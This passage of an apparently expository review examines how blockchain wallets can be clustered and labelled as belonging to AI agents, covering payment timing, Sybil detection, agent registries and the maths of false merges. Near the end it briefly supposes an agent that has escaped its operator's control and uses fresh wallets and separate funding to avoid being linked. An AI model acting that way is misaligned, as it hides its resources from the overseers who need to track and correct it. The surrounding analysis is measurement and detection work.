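Payments spread evenly around the clock cancel out and give 0. If every payment falls at the same hour, the average arrow has length 1 and the amplitude is 2. Here is the calculation for two wallets with four payments each:

| | Flat wallet | Daytime wallet |
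|---|---|---|
| Hours of payments | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 9, 12, 15, 18 |
| Angles | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 135°, 180°, 225°, 270° |
| Mean cosine | 0 | −0.60 |
| Mean sine | 0 | −0.25 |
| Length of average arrow | 0 | 0.65 |
| Amplitude | 0 | 1.31 |

Step 4 doubles the number to make it easier to interpret. If a wallet's payment rate rises and falls in a smooth daily wave, an amplitude of 0.5 means that its busiest moment is 50% busier than average. A wallet that pays steadily for 16 hours a day and stops for the other eight has an amplitude of about 0.83.

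The four-payment example shows the arithmetic, but a real wallet needs far more payments. A wallet that paid at random times around the clock would score about 0.8 on average after five payments, because five random arrows rarely cancel out. After 50 payments, it would average 0.25. Ling and colleagues therefore calculated the amplitude only for payers with at least 50 payments. This leaves out most wallets, since 72.64% of payers on Base were active on a single day.

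They compared three groups of payers: customers of services advertised in the main x402 catalogue, members of operator clusters, and wallets whose money provably moved in a loop.

| Group | Median amplitude | Still active after four weeks, of those active after one | Median active span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers of advertised services | 0.79 | 59% | 16 days |
| Operator clusters | 0.12 | 80% | 48 days |
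| Provably circular payers | 0.08 | 94% | 220 days |

The first group's activity roughly follows the daily rhythm of someone who sleeps eight hours, while activity in the operator and circular groups is nearly flat. Wallets in those two groups also last much longer. Only about 2% of them were active on just one day, contrary to the common assumption that a wallet used once and dropped must be a bot. A script keeps running until somebody stops it, while customers of real services try something and leave.

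Ling and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well the amplitude separates the groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen payer from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen payer from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Payers of advertised services tended to have higher amplitudes than circular payers (AUC 0.85) and operator payers (AUC 0.78). The second figure is lower partly because 7.4% of the operator payers had amplitudes above 1.5, a very strong daily rhythm. Some of those wallets may well serve real people.

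The amplitude of a wallet's daily rhythm mostly reflects what triggers its payments, so it isn't a reliable way to tell AI agents from people. An AI agent that buys data whenever its user asks a question transacts during the user's waking hours. One that works through the night on its own has the same flat rhythm as a script that pays itself, so by this measure the most autonomous agents would resemble manufactured traffic.

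### Machine or human, same controller or different

The AUC figures above measure how well kinds of payer can be told apart. Clustering requires determining whether two particular wallets have the same controller, and a good score on the first task is only weak evidence of performance on the second. If 200 operators run five bots each, a perfect classifier would recognise all 1,000 wallets as bots. Linking every pair of bots would then join 499,500 pairs, of which only 2,000 (0.4%) share an operator.

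The amplitude is especially unsuited to linking pairs because it ignores when the daily peak falls. This helps when comparing payers across time zones, but a wallet active by day in Tokyo can have the same score as one active by day in New York. Wallets with flat daily activity have hardly any peak to compare. For example, the hubs of lnpay and t54, two separate operators, scored 0.010 and 0.032.

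Most research on bots also classifies wallets by kind rather than by owner. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, labelled the 270 ordinary accounts that had sent transactions in two blocks in September 2022, and found 137 bots and 133 humans. Their best models told the two apart with 83% accuracy. One of the most useful features estimates sleep by dividing a wallet's history into two-day periods, finding the longest gap between transactions in each, and averaging those gaps. The average should be at least a night's sleep for a person, but it is only ten minutes for a bot that transacts every ten minutes. They also let an algorithm group the accounts without labels. One of the resulting groups consisted mostly of exchange deposit wallets, which share a function but need not belong to the same exchange.

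Comparing wallets in pairs doesn't solve this if the labels are still about kinds, as Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, illustrate. They looked for the wallets behind Sybil attacks without using any transfers between them. Their method writes each wallet's history as a string of symbols. One symbol gives the gap since the last transaction, sorted into 16 sizes from "same block" to "over 30 days". Others describe how the transaction ran and which contract function it called. The program then compresses the strings with gzip, a common file compressor, separately and joined together:

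distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

If two wallets' transaction histories compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 550 bytes together, the distance between them is (550 − 400)/500 = 0.3. The compressor has reused patterns from one history to shorten the other, so the same script may have produced both. Unrelated histories share few patterns, so their distance is close to 1.

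Bartnicki and Chudziak took equal numbers of Sybil wallets, ordinary users and arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences between markets. They checked how often a wallet's nearest neighbour was of the same type. The figure was 52% using gaps alone and 70% using all the symbols, compared with 33% by chance. It fell to 62% when they matched a wallet's later behaviour against other wallets' earlier behaviour, so profiles go out of date.

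In the test, about three quarters of a Sybil wallet's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybils. The test counted any Sybil wallet as a correct neighbour, even one with a different owner, so it is unknown how many belonged to the same person. The result therefore doesn't establish the suggestion that an auditor could expand one suspicious wallet into a complete coordinated cluster.

Synchronised starts are a little closer to what clustering needs. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) reports that Sybil wallets tend to have similar times for their first transaction, first funding for fees and first airdrop activity. A model using these times and transfer data found 91.8% of the Sybil addresses. But it, too, only sorted wallets into Sybils and others. An airdrop also prompts thousands of honest users to start in the same week.

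### Unrelated agents that act in step

AI agents with different owners can look more synchronised than people ever do. The best evidence comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest on Base in early 2026 in which 3,505 vaults held their users' own ether and an AI agent traded for each one. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour on March 1. A rule that linked wallets for buying the same token in the same hour would have joined 1.19 million pairs. Nearly all of them would be false merges, unless many users had secretly entered with several wallets. (The contest allowed one vault per wallet, which doesn't rule that out.)

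According to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), the agents traded in the same market and ran on the same language model with the same prompt template, and the platform called each one 12 to 15 times an hour. Before launch, some agents had begun to trade based on how much time had passed, giving reasons such as the number of cycles since their last trade. The developers changed the prompt to discourage this.

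A later platform from the same developers runs agents every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour or four hours, and on triggers that the agents create. If two unrelated users both choose "every hour", their agents will act at the same intervals, and also in the same minute if the platform starts all hourly jobs together.

Outside events also change the activity of many wallets at once. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments jumped by about 1.5 million a day in October 2025 at the launch of PING, a token that people could obtain by making payments. On January 1, 2026, payments fell by about 684,000 a day when the largest facilitator began charging a fee. An analyst who knew about neither event might take these simultaneous changes as signs of common control.

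The timing of an AI agent's actions on the web depends heavily on its software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of browser agents and trained a classifier to recognise which of 14 language models each agent was using. The classifier scored up to 96% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and pauses were the most useful feature. But a classifier trained on agents in one browser software did little better than chance when the same models ran in different browser software.

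In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could distinguish six agent systems using request timing together with connection data and browser behaviour, even though three of the systems ran on the same model.

Everyone who uses the same pairing of model and software therefore shares the same timing. Both studies were about web browsing, so applying them to wallets is an extrapolation. A website can log every click to the millisecond, while a blockchain shows only payments, timed by the block that contains them. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier averaged an F1 of 0.27 after ten events and needed about 100 to reach 0.72, and many agents' wallets will never make that many payments.

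An operator can add random delays to avoid detection. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, delays greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained without delayed examples, but retraining with them recovered most of the loss. Retraining requires labelled examples, however, and an analyst of agents' wallets would have few.

### Coincidences that are harder to explain

Some behavioural evidence is strong enough to take seriously by itself. For example, the three wallets in the self-payment campaign of November 2025 all stopped within two seconds of one another. If they had been unrelated and each had stopped at a random moment that day, the chance of this happening would be about one in 600 million.

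The calculation rules out coincidence, but the three wallets could still have stopped together without sharing an operator. Each was making about seven payments a second, so all three would have stopped at once if the service that submitted their payments had failed. However, a failure would probably have interrupted other customers too, and the wallets could have resumed afterwards. They never did, which makes a deliberate shutdown more likely. Even then, whoever shut them down may have been running them for somebody else.

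Ling and colleagues also found that the relayers ranked fourth to twelfth by traffic each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of all x402 payments on Base. Nine independent businesses are unlikely to end up with such equal shares, and the obvious explanation is that a single operator's software divides its work evenly among them. In the cluster around a service called ainalyst, a payer sent money back to the hub 16 seconds after the hub had funded it, and this timing strengthens the link that the transfers already suggest.

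An agent's settings could provide similar evidence. On DX Terminal Pro, users set five sliders with five positions each and could add a written strategy, and the platform stored both on the blockchain. There were more vaults than the 3,125 possible slider combinations, so many strangers must have had identical slider settings. Two vaults with the same long written strategy are much more likely to have the same owner, unless users were sharing strategies.

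### How much a match is worth

If an analyst applies a behavioural test to random pairs of wallets, almost all the links it reports can be wrong, even if the test sounds accurate. Suppose there are 50,000 agent wallets and each controller has exactly five. A timing test correctly links 90% of the pairs that share a controller (its sensitivity) and wrongly links 1% of the pairs that don't (its false positive rate). These rates are invented for illustration.

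| | Pairs that share a controller | Pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 1,249,875,000 |
| Linked by the test | 90,000 | 12,498,750 |

The test links about 12.6 million pairs, of which only 90,000 (0.7%) are correct. On average, it links each wallet to 3.6 of its four true partners and 500 unrelated wallets. For half of the links to be correct, the false positive rate on random pairs would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 14,000.

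The same test is far more useful when there is already some reason to suspect a pair. A match is 90 times as likely for a pair with one controller as for a pair with two (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds of common control by 90. For a random pair the odds start at about 1 to 12,500 and rise to 1 to 139. If a shared funder or other evidence has already made common control an even bet, they rise from 1 to 1 to 90 to 1, and the link is right about 99% of the time. (The figure is for one pair at a time; chaining many such decisions into clusters compounds the errors.)

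The 99% figure holds only if a timing match is as rare among unrelated wallets that share a funder as among unrelated wallets in general. This often won't be true for AI agents. Suppose the shared funder is a platform that supplies wallets to many customers and runs all their agents on one scheduler. Two unrelated customers' agents might then match 60% of the time instead of 1%. A match would multiply the odds that the wallets are related by only 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to 60%.

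An analyst would therefore need the false positive rate among unrelated customers of the same platform, which none of these studies measured. The records of DX Terminal Pro could provide a first estimate, since its agents shared a model, a prompt and a scheduler but mostly had different owners.

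## Deciding which clusters belong to AI agents

Even a perfect clustering, with exactly one controller per cluster and one cluster per controller, would not identify the AI agents, because a cluster's controller might be a person, an exchange, a company's payroll script or a language model. Clustering establishes who can move the money, but an analyst needs other evidence to determine what decides to move it. The analyst also has the difficult task of deciding what counts as one agent.

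### 100 wallets, and 100, 10 or 1 holders

In a hypothetical case, 100 wallets hold $60 each. One platform holds all the keys and can sign transactions alone. The platform has ten customers, and each customer runs ten agents that pay from separate wallets. Each customer started with one agent, which then launched nine copies of itself.

| Unit of count | What counts as one holder | Holders | Average holding |
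|---|---|---|---|
| Running agent | one program making its own payment decisions | 100 | $60 |
| Operator's fleet | all the agents that one customer runs | 10 | $600 |
| Agent population | an original agent and its copies | 10 | $600 |
| Key-holding platform | all the wallets the platform can sign for | 1 | $6,000 |

Every row totals $6,000, but if a server costs $20 a day, the average holder could pay for one server for 3, 30 or 300 days, depending on the row. No agent could actually pay for 300 days, because that money belongs to ten different customers.

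The right unit depends on the question. Counting platforms shows who could freeze the money, and counting operators shows how concentrated the market is. Populations are the right unit for asking whether copies could outlive their operator, provided the copies can share their funds. Fleets and populations coincide in this example only because every customer started from one agent. They would differ if an operator ran ten unrelated agents, or if an agent paid to start copies under somebody else's account.

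A perfect clustering by controller gives a single cluster, as in the last row. If each customer held the keys, there would be ten clusters, and if each agent had sole control of its key, there would be 100. The number of clusters therefore depends on who controls the keys, even when the number of agents stays the same.

Counting running agents directly isn't easy either. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that systems for proving personhood tie an account to a human body or a social network, and that neither works for software that anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. It suggests fingerprinting models, having operators vouch for their agents, or requiring a deposit, and concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct entities. (A model fingerprint would not separate two copies, which would have the same one.)

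Counts of agents, wallets and people can differ widely. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry, all registered within eight hours. They belonged to 394 owner wallets. The largest owner had 779 agents, and the top ten had 51.4% of the total. There is a similar gap on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though its accounts are not wallets. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that an exposed database listed only 17,000 human owners, a ratio of 88 to 1.

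### What a registration is worth

A public registry is the most obvious source of labels, because somebody has declared that an address belongs to an agent. Xiong and colleagues checked the registration files behind all 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
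| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row covers about 12,000 registrations, or 7% of the total. Most registrations are placeholders, so registration alone is not enough to label a wallet "AI agent".

The test behind the 7% is itself rough. A file passed only if its type field exactly matched the standard's identifier, so a working agent with a slightly wrong file would fail. The file also had to declare a service, but the service didn't have to work. Repeated descriptions are another reason for doubt. About 99,000 registrations had a usable description, but there were only 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common covered 77% of these registrations. Some of the repetition may come from single operators registering in bulk, and some from the default text of a popular tool.

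Xiong and colleagues also looked for agents that had a fairly complete file and whose owner had acted on the registration after creating it. Only about 1,600 agents (0.9%) qualified. The researchers call this group "genuine", but the test measures the owner's upkeep rather than the agent's work, so it would exclude an agent that ran for months without needing a change to its file.

Registrations can also name the wrong party, because some platforms register agents that they do not run. Nookplot, as described earlier, passed nearly all its identities on to other addresses. Execution Market sent 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses. Olas instead keeps 605 identities, each linked to a different service, in one shared contract, so using the owner's address as the label would make these 605 agents look like one holder. Xiong and colleagues attribute 9,726 registrations, 5.6% of the total,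 to seven such platforms. The true share could be higher, since they examined only the 50 largest recipients on each chain and could not identify all of those.

Jin and colleagues checked whether registered agents' wallets had been used. They sampled 746 identities that publish tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. These reduced to 605 wallets, of which 445 (73.55%) had sent at least one successful transaction between January 1 and August 1, 2026. The share was 91% on BNB Smart Chain, 85% on Base and 40% on Celo, a smaller network. Celo has by far the most identities of this kind, so weighting the three networks by their number of publishers would lower the overall share to about 63%.

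The figure of 445 is not a reliable count of working AI agents. Some of the wallets are the owner's address, so a person's own trading could make an agent look active. The study could also miss active agents, because it counted only transactions that a wallet had sent itself. When an agent pays through x402, the relayer submits the payment, so an agent that had bought data every hour since January could appear in the inactive group.

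### Labels from payments

Ling and colleagues named x402 clusters in a separate step from clustering, using the main catalogue of sellers, where operators advertise their receiving addresses under their own domains. The clusters that received names accounted for 67.76% of payments on Base. A catalogue name is fairly good evidence of who runs the receiving address, but much weaker evidence about the payers, because a company can advertise services for agents and have people, scripts or its own test wallets as customers.

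An analyst could instead start from a payment and look for the registered agent that received it. Xiong and colleagues tried this and found the match clear only when the payment goes directly to a wallet that exactly one agent lists at that moment. If three agents list the same wallet and $10 arrives, the ledger doesn't show which of them earned it.

The match fails completely for agents that work through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace whose escrow contract holds each buyer's money and later pays the agent at an address recorded for the job. None of these payout addresses appeared among the wallets that agents listed in the registry. An agent could therefore be registered at one address and paid at another, and an analyst relying on registry labels would miss that income.

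Agents with at least one clear payment on Base had received a median total of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. Both figures exclude escrow income and everything sent to shared wallets, so they describe the agents that are easiest to trace.

### Investment agents and their published treasuries

Projects often announce their agents' addresses. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied agents for decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts run the exchanges and lending services. They began with 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI and chose ten investment agents to examine closely.

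Only three of the ten traded actively with pooled funds. Two put users' money into passive strategies such as interest-bearing vaults, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had addresses that anyone could audit, but Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the software had executed those trades by itself or a person had signed them. The code of the agent framework ElizaOS is public, for example, but the settings of a particular deployed agent are not, and a transfer from the agent's wallet looks the same whether the program or a developer started it.

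The study picked large projects of different types rather than a random sample, so its figure of three in ten can't be applied to the whole market. Interviews with the teams behind the two leading frameworks also suggest that the share is low, however. The team at Virtuals, where more than 17,000 agents had launched, said that most had only basic connections to outside services and that few had advanced execution. Both teams had a commercial reason to claim more, which makes their answers more believable.

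The study also suggests that published addresses can leave out most of the money. It gives the assets under management for five of the ten projects as of November 30, 2025, which total about $7.1 million, and Giza accounts for 97% of this. Giza reported 30,000 agents and $6.9 million, or about $230 per agent, spread over its users' individual wallets, and the study found no public list of those wallets. An analyst who relied on announced treasuries would have found the famous agents, including AIXBT with $3,393, but missed nearly all the assets. The unit matters here too, because Giza's $6.9 million could belong to 30,000 agents, to however many people own the wallets, or to one company if Giza could move the funds alone, which the study doesn't say.

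### Labels from behaviour

When nobody has announced that an AI agent controls a cluster, an analyst can train a model to recognise wallets that behave like those of known agents. The model could use machine-like timing as an input, though this doesn't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script.

A commercial screening system shows what can happen to the label. Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale*, describes a model with a class called "ai_agent", meant for autonomous economic agents. An audit of the 10,007 Ethereum addresses in this class found that the largest groups were:

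- routers, which are contracts that pass people's trades on to exchanges
- bots that profit from the order of transactions within a block
- operators of validation services
- automated investment vaults

None of these needs a language model, and a router makes no decisions of its own. The class counted as clean in the audit because nearly every address fitted the definition chosen in advance. That definition is reasonable for a company that wants to separate automated activity from crime, but someone who took the label literally and added up the balances would be measuring the holdings of DeFi software in general.

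The model's accuracy figures have the same problem. With a threshold that flags one Ethereum address in 1,000, it recognised 78.5% of the labelled agents. The dataset has about 323 million Ethereum addresses, so the threshold flags about 323,000, of which some 7,900 are labelled as agents. The other 315,000 may include unlabelled agents, ordinary bots and mistakes, and Korolev acknowledges that the share of false positives is unknown.

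People can also pose as agents. On Moltbook, according to Wiz, a person could publish posts as an "AI agent" by sending a simple web request. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz saying that the platform had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a human with a script. The incentive to pretend is probably stronger when a project sells a token by claiming that its agent acts independently.

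### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Some companies that build wallets and payment systems for agents argue that an agent with a wallet can earn and spend money, and so survive on its own.

Allen and colleagues reject this and separate two meanings of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent, and the operator can still switch off the server. In their view, the wallet provides automation, because the agent can pay without a person approving each transaction. Software can also do this through a bank's systems. They grant that blockchains may treat payments from agents and people more neutrally than a bank would.

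The companies' argument is most plausible when the agent has sole control of its key, because the operator can then shut down the server but can't take the money. But an agent with a wallet doesn't necessarily have sole control. For the usual products, where the operator or a platform can also sign transactions or freeze the funds, Allen and colleagues have the better argument.

The dispute matters for labelling because a $5 data purchase leaves the same transfer on the ledger whether a fixed script made it on schedule, a model chose it and a person approved it, or a model chose and signed it without asking anyone. An estimate of how much commerce AI directs should include both cases in which a model made the choice, while an estimate of what AI can spend unsupervised should include only the last. A single "AI agent" label does not distinguish between these cases.

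Yu and colleagues propose that agents publish signed records connecting each decision to its trade, or run in sealed processors that can prove which program issued a transaction. This would help rule out a person signing by hand, but not a person typing "buy this token now" into the agent's instructions, unless the record covered the instructions too.

### Testing a clustering on known agents

No published study appears to have measured false merges and false splits on wallets known to belong to AI agents. Ling and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues grouped real wallets from the agent economy but had no independent list of who controlled them. Korolev tested whether the system could recognise one entity's addresses on several blockchains, but did not test AI agents separately. The system failed. Its cluster purity on Ethereum, meaning the share of addresses that belong to their cluster's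 main owner, was 0.41, and the test required 0.90.

Researchers could create the ground truth by running agents themselves, because they would know every address and have logs of every decision. Several laboratories would have to take part, each with its own keys. A single team holding all the keys would control every wallet, so a heuristic that merged them all would be correct. Each laboratory would run fleets of agents, fund them in different ways and keep a complete list of addresses. An outside analyst would then cluster the addresses on the blockchain without seeing the lists, and the laboratories would score the result with pairwise precision and recall.

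The laboratories' records would be complete, so any address in a cluster that was missing from them would definitely be a false merge. The lists from European service providers could not establish this.

The weakness of this test is that the researchers choose the behavior that the heuristics detect. If they fund each fleet from a single treasury, a first-funder rule is almost guaranteed to find it. The test would also be small, so even if none of the clusters from 50 separate fleets contained an outside address, the true share of contaminated clusters could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

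Operators could disclose their records instead. The company behind the trading contest DX Terminal Pro, for instance, presumably knows which user owned each of its 3,505 vaults. Those records would allow a large test with real money, but every agent ran on the same platform and schedule, so the result might not carry over to agents elsewhere. Companies may also leave out wallets that would embarrass them, in which case a correct link to a hidden wallet would count as a false merge. Public announcements are even less useful, because Yu and colleagues list only one treasury address per project, and a single address provides no pairs to test.

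A registry that listed all of an agent's addresses would be more convenient. ERC-8004 comes close, since it records an owner, a payment wallet and optional links to identities on other blockchains. But only 629 of the 173,473 registrations in the study by Xiong and colleagues, or 0.4%, claimed an identity on more than one main network. When the payment wallet is the owner's address, those two fields give only one address. Owners also decide what to list, so the recorded addresses will tend to be ones that were already easy to connect.

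Seized or leaked systems avoid this selection by the owner. The test of Chainalysis described earlier used police data from seized services, and a seized agent server might also contain logs showing whether a person approved each payment. The Moltbook database linked agents to their owners, as such a test requires, although Wiz mentions no wallets. Outsiders could change that database as well as read it, so an analyst using leaked records would have to make sure that nobody had edited them. Seizures and leaks mostly involve criminal or careless operators, whose agents may not resemble those of a well-run company.

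The most serious bias is that agents that announce themselves may differ from those that don't. An agent that sells services needs customers to find it, so it has reason to keep one address and build a record there. A trading agent guarding its strategy, a criminal's agent, or an agent that has escaped its operator's control would have reason to use fresh wallets and separate sources of funds. Suppose a heuristic finds 90% of the true pairs among announced agents and 20% among silent ones, and announced agents have a tenth of all true pairs. Overall recall would be 27%, but recall measured only on announced agents would be 90%. Correcting for this bias requires knowing how many silent agents there are and how they behave.

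Laboratories could narrow the gap between test agents and real ones by instructing some test agents to keep their addresses from being linked. The results would at least show which heuristics fail first when an agent tries to hide, though a real agent with more at stake might try harder.

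## How a few wrong links spoil a whole clustering

Even if a test on known agents showed how often a heuristic links unrelated addresses, that rate would be a poor guide to the quality of the clusters. Clustering programs join address A to address C whenever both are linked to address B, so one wrong link between A and B merges everything already joined to A with everything already joined to B.

Suppose two operators have 100 addresses each, and a heuristic has grouped both sets perfectly. The two clusters contain 9,900 pairs of addresses, all correct. One false link between the clusters merges them and adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 false pairs, so pairwise precision falls from 1 to just under 0.5. The number of false pairs is the product of the two cluster sizes, so a false link adds one false pair when it joins two lone addresses and a million when it joins two clusters of 1,000. A missing link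 usually does less harm, because two addresses with no direct link can still be grouped through a third address linked to both.

### One false link per agent

Random graph theory shows how scattered false links can join unrelated wallets into large clusters. In a simple model, 10,000 agents each have one wallet and a different controller, which gives about 50 million pairs of wallets. A heuristic wrongly links each pair with the same small probability, independently of the others.

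Suppose a search starts from one agent and follows false links outwards. If agents have half a false link each on average, the search reaches an average of 0.5 agents at the first step, 0.25 at the second and so on, and soon ends. The average agent is then in a group of two, counting itself. If agents have more than one false link each on average, each step tends to reach more agents than the last, and the search can reach much of the population. The threshold is one false link per agent, or a false-link rate of 1 in 10,000.

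Above the threshold, let s be the share of agents in the largest group and c the average number of false links per agent. An agent stays outside the group only if none of its links leads into it. On average c × s of them do, so the chance that none does is about exp(−cs). This gives s = 1 − exp(−cs), which has to be solved by trial:

| False-link rate | False links in total | False links per agent (c) | Largest wrong group |
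|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 | usually under 30 agents |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 1.5 | about 5,800 agents |
| 2 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | about 8,000 agents |
| 3 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 3 | about 9,400 agents |

If the heuristic wrongly links 2 in 10,000 unrelated pairs, it is right about 99.98% of them, yet 80% of the agents fall into one cluster. That cluster wrongly groups about 32 million pairs of agents, more than 3,000 for every false link.

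The threshold also falls as the population grows. A heuristic that wrongly links 1 pair in 20,000 is safe for 10,000 agents, but with 40,000 agents it produces two false links per agent, and 80% of the agents again merge into one cluster. A clustering method that passed a test on a small sample could therefore fail on the full population, even with the same error rate per pair.

The invented timing test described earlier had 50,000 wallets, five for each of 10,000 controllers. If the true links hold each controller's wallets together, the threshold is again an average of one false link per controller, or 5,000 in total because each link joins two controllers. At a false positive rate of one in 14,000, half of the test's links would be correct, but the 90,000 false ones would join practically all the controllers' wallets into one cluster. Keeping false links below 5,000 would require a rate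 under one in 250,000, at which about 95% of the links would be correct.

### Errors that gather at hubs

In practice, errors are correlated. Exchanges, relayers and escrow contracts deal with thousands of unrelated users, so a rule that misclassifies one of them as a private wallet produces thousands of wrong links.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 agents received their first money from one exchange wallet that the analyst did not recognise. The 2,000 false links would put all of these agents in one cluster. The same number of links placed at random would be well below the threshold and leave only small groups. If another 2,000 agents used a second unrecognised exchange, a single agent that had used both would join the two clusters.

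Damage can also be limited when false links are concentrated among a few agents. If a platform runs one agent for each of 100 unrelated customers, all on the same schedule, a timing rule may link every pair, making 4,950 false links. These produce only one wrong cluster of 100 agents, because 99 links are enough to connect the group and the rest are redundant. Scattered across 10,000 agents, the same number of false links would nearly reach the threshold. An analyst therefore can't predict a collapse from the average error rate without also knowing where the errors fall.

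### Why Bitcoin's clusters mostly held together

Bitcoin has had far more than enough transactions for such a collapse, and the common-input heuristic did produce some very large clusters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter examined the first seven years of the blockchain. Excluding the Mt. Gox cluster, which had over 10 million addresses, they found 1,955 "super-clusters" with at least 1,000 addresses each. These held 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs.

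Many of the super-clusters were correct, or nearly so, because large services do control that many addresses. They also made the rest of the network easier to interpret, because once an analyst can name an exchange's cluster, one party to each of its deposits and withdrawals is known. Some services did not form a super-cluster. The heuristic left much of Coinbase's activity in separate clusters, for example, so it did not reveal all of Coinbase's dealings with customers.

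The way clusters grew matters more for collapse. For each merge, Harrigan and Fretter recorded the sizes of the clusters that joined the largest one. The median was one address, and over the last 30 million transactions even the 99th percentile was one. Clusters therefore nearly always grew by absorbing single addresses, and two large clusters rarely merged. This is one of their main explanations for why such a simple rule worked so well, along with address reuse and avoidable merging. It also means that clusters from one year usually remain valid the next.

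Mergers of two large clusters are rare, so they are a useful warning sign of false links. Harrigan and Fretter identified the 0.01% of transactions that had enlarged clusters the most during Mt. Gox's lifetime. Most of these transactions spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster, whose imported keys had caused the false merges.

Applying this to AI agents is an extrapolation. The alarm could catch a false link between two platforms with thousands of wallets each, but it would miss one between two agents with three wallets each, because that merge looks like ordinary growth. It would also go off when one operator combines the earnings of two fleets in a single payment, and an analyst who then blocked the merge would create a false split.

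### Fewer links, more splits

The simplest repair is to leave out shared hubs, as Ling and colleagues did with exchanges, routers and relayers. An analyst without a good list of such services might instead ignore any address that has funded more than, say, 100 wallets. That would exclude most exchanges, but also the funder behind lnpay's 337 wallets and a successful agent that had paid for 200 copies of itself. A size cut-off is therefore most likely to break up the largest agent populations.

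Another fix is to link two wallets only when two independent tests both link them. If each test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, both will wrongly link the same pair one time in 10,000. This is a hundredfold improvement, but it only just reaches the threshold for 10,000 agents. Requiring both tests also misses more true links. If each test finds 60% of them, both tests agree on only 36%. Chaining makes up for some of this loss in a large group, where two wallets may be connected through others. An agent with just two wallets has no others to connect them, so the analyst would wrongly split it 64% of the time.

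The calculation also assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons, which isn't true of a platform with one treasury and one scheduler.

Analysts can also weight links by confidence instead of accepting or rejecting each kind of evidence entirely. Möser and Narayanan still got a giant cluster at first with a strict confidence threshold, so they also needed evidence that certain addresses belonged in separate clusters.

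### Labels as votes against a merge

Outside labels can provide that evidence. Ermilov, Panov and Yanovich, in *Automatic Bitcoin Address Clustering*, used them while building clusters, whereas analysts had mostly used them to check finished ones. They collected more than 20 million labels from 97 sources, with 305 distinct names in six categories, such as exchanges, gambling sites and drug markets. Two addresses formed a "negative pair" if they had different names from the same category, or names from two categories that seemed unlikely to share an owner.

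Their program goes through the transactions in order and scores each proposed merge:

score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − m × ln((1 − q) / q)

Here p is the probability that the heuristic's link is right, q is the probability that a negative pair actually has one owner, and m is the number of negative pairs the merge would create. The program merges the clusters if the score is positive. With p = 0.75, the link adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score. If the labels are weak evidence, with q = 0.4, each negative pair subtracts 0.41, so the program merges the clusters with two negative pairs but not with three. With q = 0.1, each subtracts 2.20, so one is enough to stop the merge. Joining ten addresses labelled as one exchange with ten labelled as another would create 100 negative pairs, so clusters with many conflicting labels almost never merge.

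Ermilov and colleagues ran the method on Bitcoin transactions up to March 2017, using a common-input rule and a change rule. In the strictest version, the program allowed no new negative pairs at all:

| | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 26.7 million addresses | 2.5 million addresses |
| Number of clusters | 14,117,435 | 14,133,381 |
| Addresses in any cluster | 95.25 million | 94.85 million |

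The program skipped 78,543 of the 44 million transactions that would have linked addresses. Skipping these, fewer than 0.2% of the total, shrank the largest cluster by 91%. Before the repair, that cluster had included labels from all six categories, among them Bitcoin Fog, Silk Road and the payment company BitPay.

The visible loss was small, about 400,000 addresses that no longer belonged to any cluster. But Ermilov and colleagues could not count the false splits because they had no independent record of ownership. There were probably some, since they found that one person owned both CoinChimp, an exchange, and BitLaunder, a mixer, and their rules forbade any cluster from containing both types of service.

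The order in which links appear can also cause errors. Suppose a false link attaches an unlabelled cluster to exchange X, and a month later a correct link connects it to its real owner, exchange Y. The program keeps the first link and rejects the second, which leaves the cluster falsely merged with X and falsely split from Y.

Votes also protect only labeled clusters, and few agents' wallets have labels. The ERC-8004 registry could supply some, but two registered agents with different names may share a controller. Treating every pair of different names as a vote against merging would split each operator's fleet into single agents, which is correct for counting agents but not for identifying who can move the money.

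### Splitting a cluster afterwards

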